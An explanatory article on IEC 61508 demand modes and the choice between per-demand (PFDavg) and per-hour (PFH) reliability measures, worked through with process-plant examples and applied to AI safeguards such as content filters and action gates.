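# Low-demand, high-demand and continuous modes for AI safeguards

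## How IEC 61508 measures a safety function

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of a plant's or machine's safety that depends on protective equipment working when it has to. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology, published the first edition in 1998. The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It has seven parts and covers any industry. Industry committees build their own standards on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries and IEC 62061 for machinery.

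Under IEC 61508, engineers express the reliability of a safety function as either its average probability of failing when something calls on it (a demand) or its number of dangerous failures per hour. The choice depends mainly on how often demands occur. Companies that operate AI models now run safety functions too, such as filters on what users may ask and checks on what an AI agent may do, and anyone giving a reliability figure for one of these must make the same choice. Engineers still disagree about which measure to use for ordinary valves, and for an AI safeguard they must also decide what counts as a demand.

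### A pressure trip

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses the example of a flare system, which burns off gas when other equipment in a process plant has to release pressure. The gas collects in a drum with a closed outlet. When the pressure in the drum reaches a set point, a sensor signals a logic solver (a small computer reserved for safety tasks), which opens a valve to let the gas flow to the flare. If the valve stays shut, a mechanical element opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure.

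Opening that valve is a safety function, which is an action that a protective system must carry out to reach or keep a safe state. A demand is an event or condition that requires the function to act. Here, the demand is the pressure reaching its set point, and the three engineers assume this happens two to five times a year. A dangerous failure stops the function from protecting when it is needed. For example, the sensor might read too low, the logic solver might hang, or the valve might stick.

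Valves can also open when nothing is wrong. Engineers call this a spurious trip, and it mostly disrupts production, though it can also reduce safety. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, describe a railway signalling system that trips without cause. Staff then have to direct trains by hand for a while, which raises the chance that someone lets two trains onto the same section of track.

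A valve that has stuck shut looks the same as a healthy closed valve. This is a standing fault, which persists until someone finds and repairs it and makes the safety function fail on every demand it affects. Plants therefore run proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal standing faults that normal operation hides. For the flare system, a technician might simulate high pressure at the sensor and watch whether the valve moves. Automatic diagnostics catch some other faults soon after they arise. Lundteigen and colleagues count these as a minor contribution to unreliability, provided that someone repairs the device promptly or the plant goes to a safe state in time, so nearly all of the unreliability comes from faults that diagnostics miss.

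### Three modes of operation

The 2010 edition sorts safety functions into three modes. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the definitions.

- **Low-demand mode:** the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year. Intertek, a testing and certification company, gives the household smoke alarm as its example. Most homes go years without a fire, and some never have one. The "push to test" button, which the householder should press every month, serves as the proof test.
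- **High-demand mode:** the function acts only on demand, and demands come more than once a year. Anti-lock brakes are a fair example. They do nothing until a wheel is about to lock, and on wet or icy roads that can happen many times in one winter.
- **Continuous mode:** the function keeps the system in a safe state as part of normal operation. The burner control of a furnace regulates the flame for as long as the furnace runs, so a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless some other protection steps in.

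The brake and burner examples come from a 2005 IEC explanation, which Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reprints. The IEC classes anti-lock brakes as acting on demand but does not specify whether the demand is low or high, which depends on the driver and the roads.

A device can operate constantly and still face few demands. A smoke alarm samples the air every minute of the day, but it is a low-demand device because fires are rare. Intertek notes that a sensor may be powered around the clock, but its mode depends on how often the hazard occurs.

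Safety functions within an industry tend to operate in the same mode. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that in a process plant, a separate control system handles normal running, and the safety functions act only when that system fails or cannot handle an event such as a fire, so they are mostly low-demand. Machine builders put many safety functions into the machine's own control system, where demands are frequent or constant. Railway signalling is continuous because the system's normal work is setting signals and switches, and every setting affects safety. Intertek notes that a product standard can require high-demand or continuous mode, in which case the designer may not claim low-demand mode.

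The frequency of demands changes the consequences of a failure. If the smoke alarm fails on Tuesday and no fire starts before the householder tests it on Friday, nobody is harmed. An engineer therefore wants to know the probability that the alarm is not working when a fire starts. If the burner control fails, the hazard may begin at once, so the engineer needs to know how often the control fails.

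### Two measures and four levels

For low-demand mode, IEC 61508 uses PFDavg, the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, which it defines as mean unavailability. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software reliability that quotes the definitions in full, connects this with a textbook interpretation of unavailability as the long-run share of time in which the function could not act if a demand came. In an invented example, a trip whose valve is stuck for 10 days in every 1,000 has a PFDavg of 0.01. Engineers calculate PFDavg from failure rates and the time between proof tests. It measures whether the function can act, not whether a working function judges the case correctly.

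For high-demand and continuous modes, the measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour over a given period. The abbreviation comes from "probability of failure per hour", a term the IEC dropped in 2010 while keeping the initials.

Each measure has its own scale of safety integrity levels (SILs), four bands of required reliability, of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

| SIL | Low-demand mode: PFDavg | High-demand and continuous modes: PFH, per hour |
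|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A low-demand function that fails on one demand in five falls outside the scheme, because there is no SIL 0. For SIL 4, the lower limit of one failure in 100,000 demands is the best rate the IEC allows anyone to claim for a single system, not a requirement that the system fail that often. The 2010 edition explains that the limits reflect what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and that simple designs may do better.

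A SIL covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random hardware failures, such as a worn valve spring, can be counted and turned into rates. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification or design, and they include all software failures. The IEC accepts that systematic failures generally can't be given a probability, but it lets a developer claim the target figure if the developer has met all of the standard's requirements. So a SIL 3 claim for a piece of software usually rests on how its makers specified, wrote and checked it, not on an observed failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. The standard also doesn't specify which SIL a given function needs. Developers determine that through a risk analysis, which starts from how much harm is tolerable and works back to how reliable the function has to be.

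### Why the tables meet at one demand a year

The two columns look unrelated until the demand rate comes in. Another of the IEC's 2005 explanations, reprinted in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, links both to the hazard rate, the number of harmful events per unit of time that remain with the safeguard in place. In low-demand mode:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFDavg

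In the other two modes the hazard rate is simply the number of dangerous failures per hour.

By the formula, a given SIL allows about the same rate of harm in either column at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, roughly 10⁴, so one demand a year is about 10⁻⁴ demands an hour. Multiplying the SIL 2 PFDavg band, 10⁻³ to 10⁻², by that rate gives 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the PFH band for SIL 2. The other three rows work out the same way.

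The PFDavg and PFH columns diverge as the demand rate moves away from one a year. Suppose a function just reaches SIL 2 with a PFDavg of 0.01. With ten demands a year, it lets through an average of one harmful event every ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high for even SIL 1 in the PFH column. With one demand every ten years, the same function lets through an average of one event every thousand years.

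The formula holds only if the safety function is sufficiently independent of whatever creates the demands. If a single fault can both raise the pressure and disable the trip, demands and failures occur together, and the product of the two averages is too low.

As Lundteigen and colleagues point out, IEC 61511 permits either PFD or PFH in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on which to pick. Their flare system example shows that the choice can change the required SIL. They tolerate 10⁻⁴ harmful events a year and, after allowing for the mechanical element behind the trip, calculate that the trip needs a PFD of 0.005 at two demands a year, which is SIL 2. At twenty demands a year (far above the real rate, and included only to show the effect), the required PFD falls to 0.0005, which is SIL 3. In both cases the trip may fail to respond to a demand 0.01 times a year. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶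 failures per hour, which is SIL 1 under PFH whatever the demand rate. The equipment and the tolerable risk are the same throughout, so a claim of "SIL 2" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

The mode also affects whether the design must survive a hardware fault, regardless of the measure used. For a SIL 2 function, IEC 61511 accepts a design that a single hardware fault can defeat in low-demand mode, but in high-demand or continuous mode the design must survive one such fault, which in practice means duplicate hardware.

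### The boundary since 1998

The first edition of IEC 61508 (1998) had only two modes, low-demand and "high demand or continuous", and the once-a-year limit was not yet the only test separating them. A function was low-demand if demands came no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as proof tests. Otherwise, it went into the other mode.

An invented example shows the effect of the additional criterion. A trip faces one demand every two years and gets a proof test every five. That is 0.5 demands and 0.2 tests a year, so demands are more than twice as frequent as tests, and the 1998 edition put the trip in high demand or continuous mode even though demands were rare. This made sense because a proof test protects people only if it finds a fault, such as a stuck valve, before a demand does. When several demands fall between tests, a demand is likely to expose the fault first.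 Lundteigen and colleagues describe the old rule as at least two proof tests between demands, but the 1998 wording has the ratio the other way round, allowing up to two demands per proof test.

The 2010 edition dropped the proof-test condition and separated high-demand from continuous mode. Under this edition, the trip in the example is low-demand. The old wording still appears elsewhere, for instance in the *mode of operation (SIL)* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online data dictionary. Two engineers can therefore classify the same function differently and each cite an IEC text.

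Which half of the rule the IEC should have kept is disputed. Kenexis, a consultancy that runs a podcast on functional safety, calls the one-year threshold technically wrong and argues that test frequency should decide the mode. It also calls the split between high-demand and continuous mode "a distinction without a difference". Lundteigen and Rausand present the one-year line to their students as an open question and add that the low-demand measure has also proved usable in part of the high-demand range. The arithmetic of the tables makes a line at one demand a year convenient, but it does not show that anything about a safety function changes there, and the critics seem to be right on that narrower point.

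The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies, but a third edition is close to publication. The contents list of IEC's committee draft of Part 4 (2025), which holds the definitions, has separate entries for low, high and continuous demand mode. IEC registered the final text of that part for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Voting on IEC's final draft of Part 1 (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and the part is still listed as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, but the page may be out of date because it lists as upcoming a draft that the IEC circulated in February 2025.

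The new edition mentions artificial intelligence only briefly. Part 1 clarifies how AI, as a class of software technology, relates to the scope of the standard, and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. The series still has no requirements of its own for deliberate attacks, apart from those at the hazard and risk analysis stage. This limit matters for AI safeguards because, unlike the gas pressure on a valve, people who want a harmful answer from an AI model adapt to its filter.

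### Three AI safeguards

The gap between activity and demand in the smoke alarm example becomes very wide with AI safeguards. A hazardous demand is a request, action or case that would lead to harm if the safeguard let it through. A safeguard may inspect millions of items for every hazardous demand, or very few items, most of them hazardous.

A filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It screens every request to an AI model or every response from it, blocks those it classes as harmful, such as a request for help making a weapon, and passes the rest.

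An action gate checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file or making a payment, and either allows or blocks it before it runs. An agent may send the gate many actions during a single task.

An escalation review is an examination, usually by people, that starts only when an alarm or a threshold flags a case. The reviewers decide whether to step in, for example by suspending an account. The standard's terms can cover these reviewers, since a note in the 1998 edition allows a person to be part of a safety-related system.

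## The case for measuring failures per demand

In oil, gas and chemical plants, engineers usually rate a safety function by its PFDavg. They install the function to make a particular accident rarer, and they can work out how much rarer from PFDavg. Lundteigen and Rausand call the inverse, 1/PFDavg, the risk reduction factor. A SIL 2 function fails on between one demand in 1,000 and one in 100, so its risk reduction factor is between 100 and 1,000. To get this factor from a figure in failures per hour, engineers also need the demand rate.

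PFDavg also measures the quality of the safeguard separately from how often demands occur. If a better pressure controller halves the demands on a trip, nobody has to reassess the trip. In their teaching slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand remark that PFD does not depend on the demand rate as such.

### Why the two numbers multiply

The formula from the IEC's explanation, hazard rate = demand rate × PFDavg, follows from counting unanswered demands. If a plant runs for T years with d demands a year, about d × T demands arrive. The safety function cannot act for a fraction PFDavg of that time. If demands arrive independently of whether the function is working, the same fraction of them arrive while it is down, so about d × T × PFDavg demands go unanswered. Dividing by T gives a hazard rate of d × PFDavg.

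Only the middle step requires demands and faults to be independent. Demands must also be rare enough that more than one seldom occurs while a fault is hidden. Otherwise the product can exceed the rate at which the function fails. In *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, King treats this as a sign that the analyst has used the wrong calculation.

### From fault rate to PFDavg

A plant can rarely observe the PFDavg of a single device. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that develops two hidden dangerous faults per million hours and gets one proof test a year. On average, it would go through about 56 annual tests before one found a fault. A site with 25 such components would find a fault roughly every second year, so engineers can estimate a fault rate from pooled records and use it to calculate PFDavg.

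The simplest case is a single channel, meaning one device with no duplicate. Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults that diagnostics miss, and τ the time between proof tests. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, course notes that follow a textbook by Marvin Rausand, starts from a device that has just passed its test. The probability that a fault has appeared by time t is

PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

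where the approximation is good as long as λt is small. Averaging over one test interval gives

PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

Thinking about downtime gives the same result. A fault appears in a fraction λτ of the intervals. On average it appears halfway through, so it disables the device for half of that interval.

PFD(t) follows a sawtooth pattern over time. It rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ and drops back to zero each time a technician tests the device and repairs any fault. A trip with a PFDavg of 0.01 therefore has almost a 0.02 chance of being in a failed state just before its test. The average is good enough if demands fall evenly across the interval, but it understates the risk if, for example, a plant tests every summer and most of its demands come in late spring.

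King gives an example with typical process-industry numbers. A trip that develops a dangerous fault once in 25 years (0.04 a year) and is tested every year has a PFDavg of 0.02. With one demand every ten years, the hazard rate is 0.002 a year, or one event in 500 years. Testing every six months would halve the hazard rate. A large part of the formula's appeal is that the operator can still adjust the test interval after the equipment is in place.

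The derivation assumes that a test finds every fault and leaves the device as good as new, but real tests often don't. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which nobody can test without destroying them. Other tests would expose workers to toxic gas or high pressure. A fault that the test cannot reveal carries over into the next interval, so the saw edge no longer returns to zero and λτ/2 underestimates the average probability of failure on demand.

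### Layer of protection analysis

How low PFDavg has to be depends on what else could stop a mishap from becoming an accident. King describes layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as the process sector's most widely used method for working this out. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed LOPA in the 1990s with several companies, including Dow. British fuel depots came under pressure to use it after December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield terminal and the vapour exploded.

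An analyst using LOPA takes one accident scenario, lists the events that could start it and estimates how often each occurs. For each event, the analyst multiplies that frequency by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails, and by the probability of any circumstance the accident needs, such as still air. The sum is the estimated accident rate with the existing protection. If that exceeds the tolerable rate, the tolerable rate divided by the estimated rate is the PFDavg that a further safety function must achieve.

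Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through a tank overflow of the Buncefield type. The site fills petrol tanks 50 times a year, and an operator directs the fuel to the wrong tank once in 200 fills, or 0.25 times a year. An explosion also needs delayed ignition (probability 0.8) and calm weather (0.03). The three existing layers are a high-level alarm, a cross-check by a second operator and an older automatic trip, and each fails one time in ten. The result is

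0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ explosions a year

The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷, so on this cause alone the site needs a new trip with a PFDavg of about 0.017, which is SIL 1. Chambers then adds four more causes, including a stuck level gauge and a ship that pumps too much fuel. These raise the total to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ a year and lower the required PFDavg to 0.00456, which is SIL 2. Chambers has reviewed many such studies for the regulator and warns that analysts who consider one cause at a time tend to specify too little protection.

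A probability of failure per demand lets an analyst include safeguards as different as an operator's attention, an alarm and an electronic trip in one calculation. The calculation starts with the rate of demands and multiplies it by each safeguard's failure probability to give a rate of accidents. Failure rates cannot replace these probabilities, because the product of two rates is not a rate of accidents.

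The multiplication requires the layers to be independent of one another and of the starting event. Where they are not, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) directs analysts to fault trees, which can represent shared causes. In Chambers's example, the high-level alarm takes its reading from the tank's ordinary level gauge, so the alarm gets no credit when the starting event is a stuck gauge.

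### The test schedule for the flare system

The per-demand measure becomes a problem when Lundteigen and colleagues calculate the number of proof tests their flare system needs. Their trip is allowed to miss 0.01 demands a year. The pressure sensor develops 1 hidden dangerous fault per million hours, the logic solver 0.1 and the valve 3. All three have to work, so their combined rate λ is 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At two demands a year the trip needs a PFDavg of 0.005, and solving λτ/2 = 0.005 gives a test interval τ of 2,439 hours, a little over three months. The white paper repeats this calculation for higher demand rates.

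| Demands a year | Required PFDavg | SIL | Longest test interval, hours | Proof tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 2,439 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 976 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 488 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 244 | 35.9 |

The plant needs 1.8 tests per demand, whatever the demand rate, because doubling the demand rate halves the permitted PFDavg, which halves the test interval. If the tolerable accident rate is ten times stricter, the plant needs 18 tests per demand. At twenty demands a year, that is 359 tests a year, or nearly one a day.

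The three engineers conclude that such frequent testing is unrealistic. It disrupts operations, and the extra wear would probably make the equipment less reliable. The formula leaves out this loss because it treats λ as fixed however often a technician cycles the valve. Even five demands a year, the upper end of the real range, requires nine tests.

They propose counting successful responses to real demands as tests. Each time the pressure reaches its set point and the valve opens, this provides much of the information a proof test would, at no extra cost. They recommend combining credit for these responses with regular tests, under either measure, and call for an industry guideline on how to do it.

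### Real demands as tests

Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, had already worked out some of the mathematics. Their main example is the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of an oil well that seals the well if oil or gas surges up. Drilling crews also close one of these valves, the pipe ram, in ordinary work, to hold the drill pipe. If the ram fails then, the crew can repair it before an emergency. When routine use reveals every kind of fault, and the crew repairs what it finds,

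PFDavg ≈ λ × average time between routine uses

This is twice the λτ/2 that evenly spaced tests would give at the same average frequency, because routine uses come at irregular times and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

In another example, Jin and colleagues still get a good result from three pressure transmitters, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. They calculate a PFDavg of 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the group with four routine uses a year and no scheduled tests. But someone has to inspect all three transmitters after each use, because a successful response shows only that at least two of them worked. Routine use may also leave some faults hidden. For example, closing the ram to hold a pipe does not show whether the ram would leak in an emergency.

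The flare system is a harder case because all of its demands are real. If high pressure reveals that the valve has stuck, the trip has already failed, and only the mechanical element behind it prevents the accident. Jin and colleagues urge much more caution about taking credit from demands of this kind and leave them out of their calculation.

The white paper's fault rates show how much such credit could reduce testing. The trip develops a hidden fault 0.036 times a year. Without proof tests, each of those faults would be discovered only when the trip missed a demand, and the plant tolerates only 0.01 missed demands a year. So real demands can reduce testing here but cannot replace it, however many there are. If staff restart the clock for the next test after every successful response, then at twenty demands a year the trip needs about 23 tests a year instead of 36, which is still a lot for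 a plant. This assumes that demands come at random and that each response would reveal any fault.

### A changing mix of demands

A per-demand figure is attractive for an AI safeguard because traffic can double within months, and volume alone doesn't change the figure. If a hypothetical filter lets through 2% of hazardous demands, it will still let through 2% when twice as many people use the model and ask for the same kinds of things. The operator can double the estimated number of harmful answers without measuring the filter again.

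The phrase "the same kinds of things" matters more for a filter than for a valve. A stuck valve fails on every demand, whatever raised the pressure, but a working filter may catch one harmful request and miss another. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) expresses the probability of failure for software in general as a sum. Each possible demand has some probability of coming up in use, and the sum is the total of those probabilities for the demands on which the software fails. Zhao calls the full set of probabilities the operational profile. Two people who use the same program differently have different profiles, so they can face different probabilities of failure. Zhao labels the sum PFD, but it counts wrong outputs from software that is running normally, so it is closer to a miss probability than to the share of time a trip is out of action.

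Suppose the invented filter misses 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 21% of disguised ones. If 5% of harmful requests are disguised, it misses 2% overall. If half are disguised, it misses 11%, even though the filter hasn't changed. The same problem arises with an action gate when an operator gives the agent new tools, because the agent then proposes kinds of actions that the earlier measurement did not cover.

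The way developers test a safeguard can also distort the figure. Zhao distinguishes tests designed to find faults, which deliberately favour hard cases, from tests that estimate how often failures will occur in use. A failure rate taken directly from fault-finding tests is a biased estimate for ordinary traffic. Testers can correct this by weighting each result by how common that kind of case is in use. Similarly, an operator who keeps separate miss rates for plain and disguised requests can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

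That correction requires counting the harmful requests of each kind, including those the filter missed. It is also hard to keep current, because people whose requests are blocked may rephrase them until one gets through. When they do, demand rate can no longer simply be multiplied by PFDavg, because that calculation requires demands to arrive independently of where the safeguard fails.

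## The case for measuring failures per hour

The product formula, hazard rate = demand rate × PFDavg, also overestimates the hazard rate when demands are independent of faults but very frequent. King takes the trip described earlier, which has a PFDavg of 0.02, and raises its demands to 100 a year. The formula gives 100 × 0.02, or two harmful events a year. But the trip breaks only once in 25 years, and while it works it responds to every demand. If each fault leads to one accident, the plant can't average more than one accident in 25 years.

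At 100 demands a year, one arrives every three or four days. A valve that sticks in March will almost certainly face a demand within weeks, so an annual test in August comes too late. The accident rate then depends on how often the valve sticks, and extra demands hardly change it. According to *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook, the idea behind PFH is that once the function has failed, a demand will most likely arrive before anyone can make the plant safe. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Calculation of PFH* that railway engineers sometimes call the measure the hazard rate, because a signal that shows green when it should show red is likely to be hazardous.

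### One formula for rare and frequent demands

Take a single device with fault rate λ, test interval τ and demand rate δ. Suppose a fault begins when there is still a time s to go before the next test. It causes an accident only if at least one demand arrives in that time. For demands that arrive at random at a constant average rate, the probability of this is 1 − e^(−δs). A fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so the average probability is

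(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−δs)) ds = 1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ)

Faults begin at rate λ, which gives

hazard rate = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ)]

The quantity δτ is the average number of demands between tests. When it is small, e^(−δτ) is close to 1 − δτ + (δτ)²/2, and the hazard rate becomes δλτ/2, which is the product formula with the usual PFDavg of λτ/2. When δτ is large, the expression in square brackets approaches 1 and the hazard rate approaches λ.

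The derivation assumes a single channel and a small λτ, so the device is working nearly all the time. It also assumes that each test finds any fault, that repair is immediate, and that the first missed demand reveals the fault, so no fault causes more than one accident.

The flare trip from the white paper has λ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With yearly tests, the two formulas give these results:

| Demands a year | Hazard rate per hour, joining formula | Hazard rate per hour, product formula | Share of demands missed, joining formula |
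|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.32% |
| 100 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.036% |

At one demand every ten years, the formulas agree to within a few per cent. At ten demands a year, the product formula gives a result five times the fault rate, while the joining formula gives 90% of the fault rate.

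In the University of Oslo thesis *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Tveit (2015) simulated a single device of this kind, with ten tests in the average time between faults. With 10, 30 and 100 demands in that time, the simulated hazard rate was 0.356, 0.666 and 0.890 times the fault rate. The joining formula gives 0.368, 0.683 and 0.900. The simulated values are slightly lower because a device that is already broken or under repair can't break again.

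Engineers also use a simpler curve, λ(1 − e^(−δτ/2)), which King plots. The chip maker Analog Devices' post *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* quotes it from an IEC technical report as the Henley-Kumamoto equation. The equation assumes that every fault occurs exactly halfway between tests. It always overestimates the hazardous event rate, by at most about 15%.

The product formula reaches λ when δτ = 2, or two demands per proof-test interval. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 set its second boundary between the modes at the same point. That boundary therefore has a firmer mathematical basis than the once-a-year limit, which the IEC kept when it dropped the second boundary.

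Ignoring the test interval can produce odd results near the limit of one demand a year. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* considers a device that nobody tests during its 20-year life, with a fault rate just under 10⁻⁷ per hour. If demands come slightly more than once a year, the device qualifies for SIL 3 under PFH. If they become slightly rarer than that, it drops to SIL 2, with a PFDavg of about 0.009, near the weak end of that level. But the λτ/2 calculation behind that PFDavg doesn't apply here, because Part 6 of IEC 61508 requires the average gap between demands to be at least ten times the test interval, which for this device would mean at most one demand in 200 years. Under the joining formula, the hazard rate is about 95% of λ both just above and just below one demand a year, so the jump disappears.

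### Which figure stays fixed

PFDavg is attractive partly because it describes the safeguard separately from its demands, but the last column of the table shows that this holds only while tests find most of the faults. When demands reveal faults first, the device spends less time broken and misses a smaller share of demands. As demands rise from 0.1 to 100 a year, the missed share falls from 1.7% to 0.036%. This moves the same device, with the same tests, from SIL 1 to SIL 3 on the PFDavg scale, even though accidents become about twenty times as frequent. The number of faults per hour, by contrast, stays fixed at high demand rates.

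Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, accepts that PFD depends on the demand rate but still wants to use PFD. Hokstad calls the split between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary" and derives a PFD that allows for demands serving as tests. Either that PFD or the hazard rate itself would then be used for both low-demand and high-demand functions, and PFH would be used mainly for continuous mode. This removes the arithmetical error, but anyone who quotes the resulting PFD also has to quote the demand rate.

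The fault rate is also useful when nobody knows the demand rate. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the functional safety consultancy exida, notes that process companies cannot check their predicted demand rate before a plant starts up. If real demands are more frequent than predicted, the hazard rate can be almost ten times the tolerable limit, even though the safety function meets its design target. exida recommends that designers assume at least one demand every ten years. If the designers of the flare trip assumed exactly one every ten years and the plant produced one a year, the hazard rate would be between seven and eight times what they expected. As long as the first missed demand revealed each fault, the hazard rate could never exceed the fault rate λ, about 21 times the expected rate, however many demands arrived.

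The choice of measure also affects what a company has to buy. King describes an oil and gas project with another flare drum. The engineers expected the trip to be low-demand until the operations staff estimated 22 demands a year. Allowing for the protection behind the trip, King estimates a 1 in 50,000 chance that a trip failure ends in an explosion. The company tolerated one explosion in a million years, so the trip could fail 0.05 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is SIL 1. The product formula would have required a PFDavg of 0.0023, which is SIL 2. King concludes that the company would have paid more to design, install and maintain a SIL 2 trip that it didn't need.

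Estimates of how common high-demand functions are in process plants differ widely. King collected five sets of safety functions from specialists and found that 1% to 10% of each set was high-demand. Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis, estimates that more than 99.9% of functions are low-demand and recalls only a handful of exceptions. King's sets are small, with eight high-demand functions among 273, but the flare project suggests that engineers may overlook some high-demand functions because they don't expect them.

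PFH is less helpful for planning maintenance. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate the PFH of their single-channel flare trip by adding up its fault rates, and the sum doesn't include the test interval. They warn that this omission has led people to think the interval is unimportant, when the formula simply can't be used to set one. The sum is 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is inside the SIL 1 band but nearly four times the 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ that the plant can tolerate. If demands came often enough to reveal every fault before a test did, more testing would not bring the rate down to that limit, and the plant would need better parts or a second trip.

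### Missed demands that nobody notices

When an overpressured drum bursts, it is obvious that its trip has failed. If a missed demand goes unnoticed, the fault remains and the trip misses the next demand too. King's trip would then stay broken for half a year on average and miss about 50 demands each time. With one fault every 25 years, that averages two missed demands a year. The same figure made no sense for accidents that reveal the fault, but it is correct when misses go unnoticed.

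Tveit's simulations include a related case in which the plant keeps running while a known fault is repaired, so demands that arrive during the repair also cause harmful events. With 1,000 demands in the average time between faults, and repairs taking 1/200 of that time, the hazard rate was six times the fault rate. Tveit quotes an engineer who considers this unusual for a single device but possible after a mild accident. For an AI filter it may be the normal case, because a harmful answer can reach a user without anyone at the company knowing. PFH would still measure how often the filter breaks, but to estimate harm, the company would also need to know how many hazardous demands get through before someone repairs it.

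### Two devices and the zone between the modes

The joining formula covers one device, but critical functions often have two, either of which can do the job. With two devices, the hazard rate can rise to a peak and then fall as demands become more frequent. Tveit also simulated this arrangement, and Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues published the results in a conference paper of the same title. An accident requires both devices to be broken at once. When demands are rare, a fault in one device stays hidden until the next test, and each additional demand is another chance for one to arrive while both devices are broken. When demands are frequent, they expose the first fault while the second device still works, and staff can repair it in time. If the plant shuts down whenever both devices are known to be broken, the hazard rate levels off at about 1% of a single device's fault rate.

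Around the peak, neither standard calculation works well. Eisinger and colleagues found that the PFD formula overstates the hazard rate and the PFH formula understates it. Understating it is the more dangerous error. In Tveit's main example, this zone runs from about 20 to 200 demands in the average time between faults of one device. If each device fails on average once in 25 years, is tested every two and a half years and takes an average of six weeks to repair, that is roughly one to eight demands a year. The zone therefore begins close to the line at which IEC 61508 switches measures. It narrows as tests become more frequent and seems to disappear when test intervals are very short.

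Eisinger and colleagues recommend simulating any system in or near this zone. Zimmermann and Hildebrandt (2024), in *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency*, have since derived exact formulas for low, medium and high demand that use both the demand rate and the test interval. The benefit of frequent demands still depends on staff recording each one and checking both devices afterwards.

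### High-demand and continuous mode

If almost every fault leads to an accident, it seems to make little difference whether a function acts on frequent demands or all the time. Marszal therefore calls high-demand and continuous mode a distinction without a difference. In both modes, a test will hardly ever find a fault before it does harm, so engineers have to calculate with frequencies. Analog Devices likewise describes continuous mode as essentially the worst case of high demand. In the joining formula, continuous mode corresponds to letting δ grow without limit.

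Marszal makes an exception for fast automatic diagnostics. A machine guard might face a demand every ten minutes and check itself every second, stopping the machine if it finds a fault. A fault that the check can detect lasts half a second on average, so the chance that a demand arrives first is about 1 in 1,200. But when a controller that holds an aircraft's rudder in position fails, the hazard begins immediately, leaving no time to detect the fault first, so duplicate equipment is almost the only protection.

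*Concepts and Requirements* makes its main distinction between functions that act on demand, whether often or seldom, and functions that act continuously. The difference is that a continuous function can create the hazard by failing. On this view, high-demand functions belong with low-demand ones, and Hokstad groups them the same way.

Some functions move from one mode to the other. *Concepts and Requirements* describes a fire pump that has a 2% chance of not starting. Once running, it fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, so it has about a 3% chance of failing during an average fire, which lasts three hours. With one fire every 20 years, the pump fails to put out a fire about once in 400 years, and more than half of those failures happen after it has started. *Choice of Demand Mode for Subsea Safety Systems* (2013), a master's thesis, describes the same problem with a blowout preventer, which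 is rarely needed but may then have to hold back the pressure in a well for weeks.

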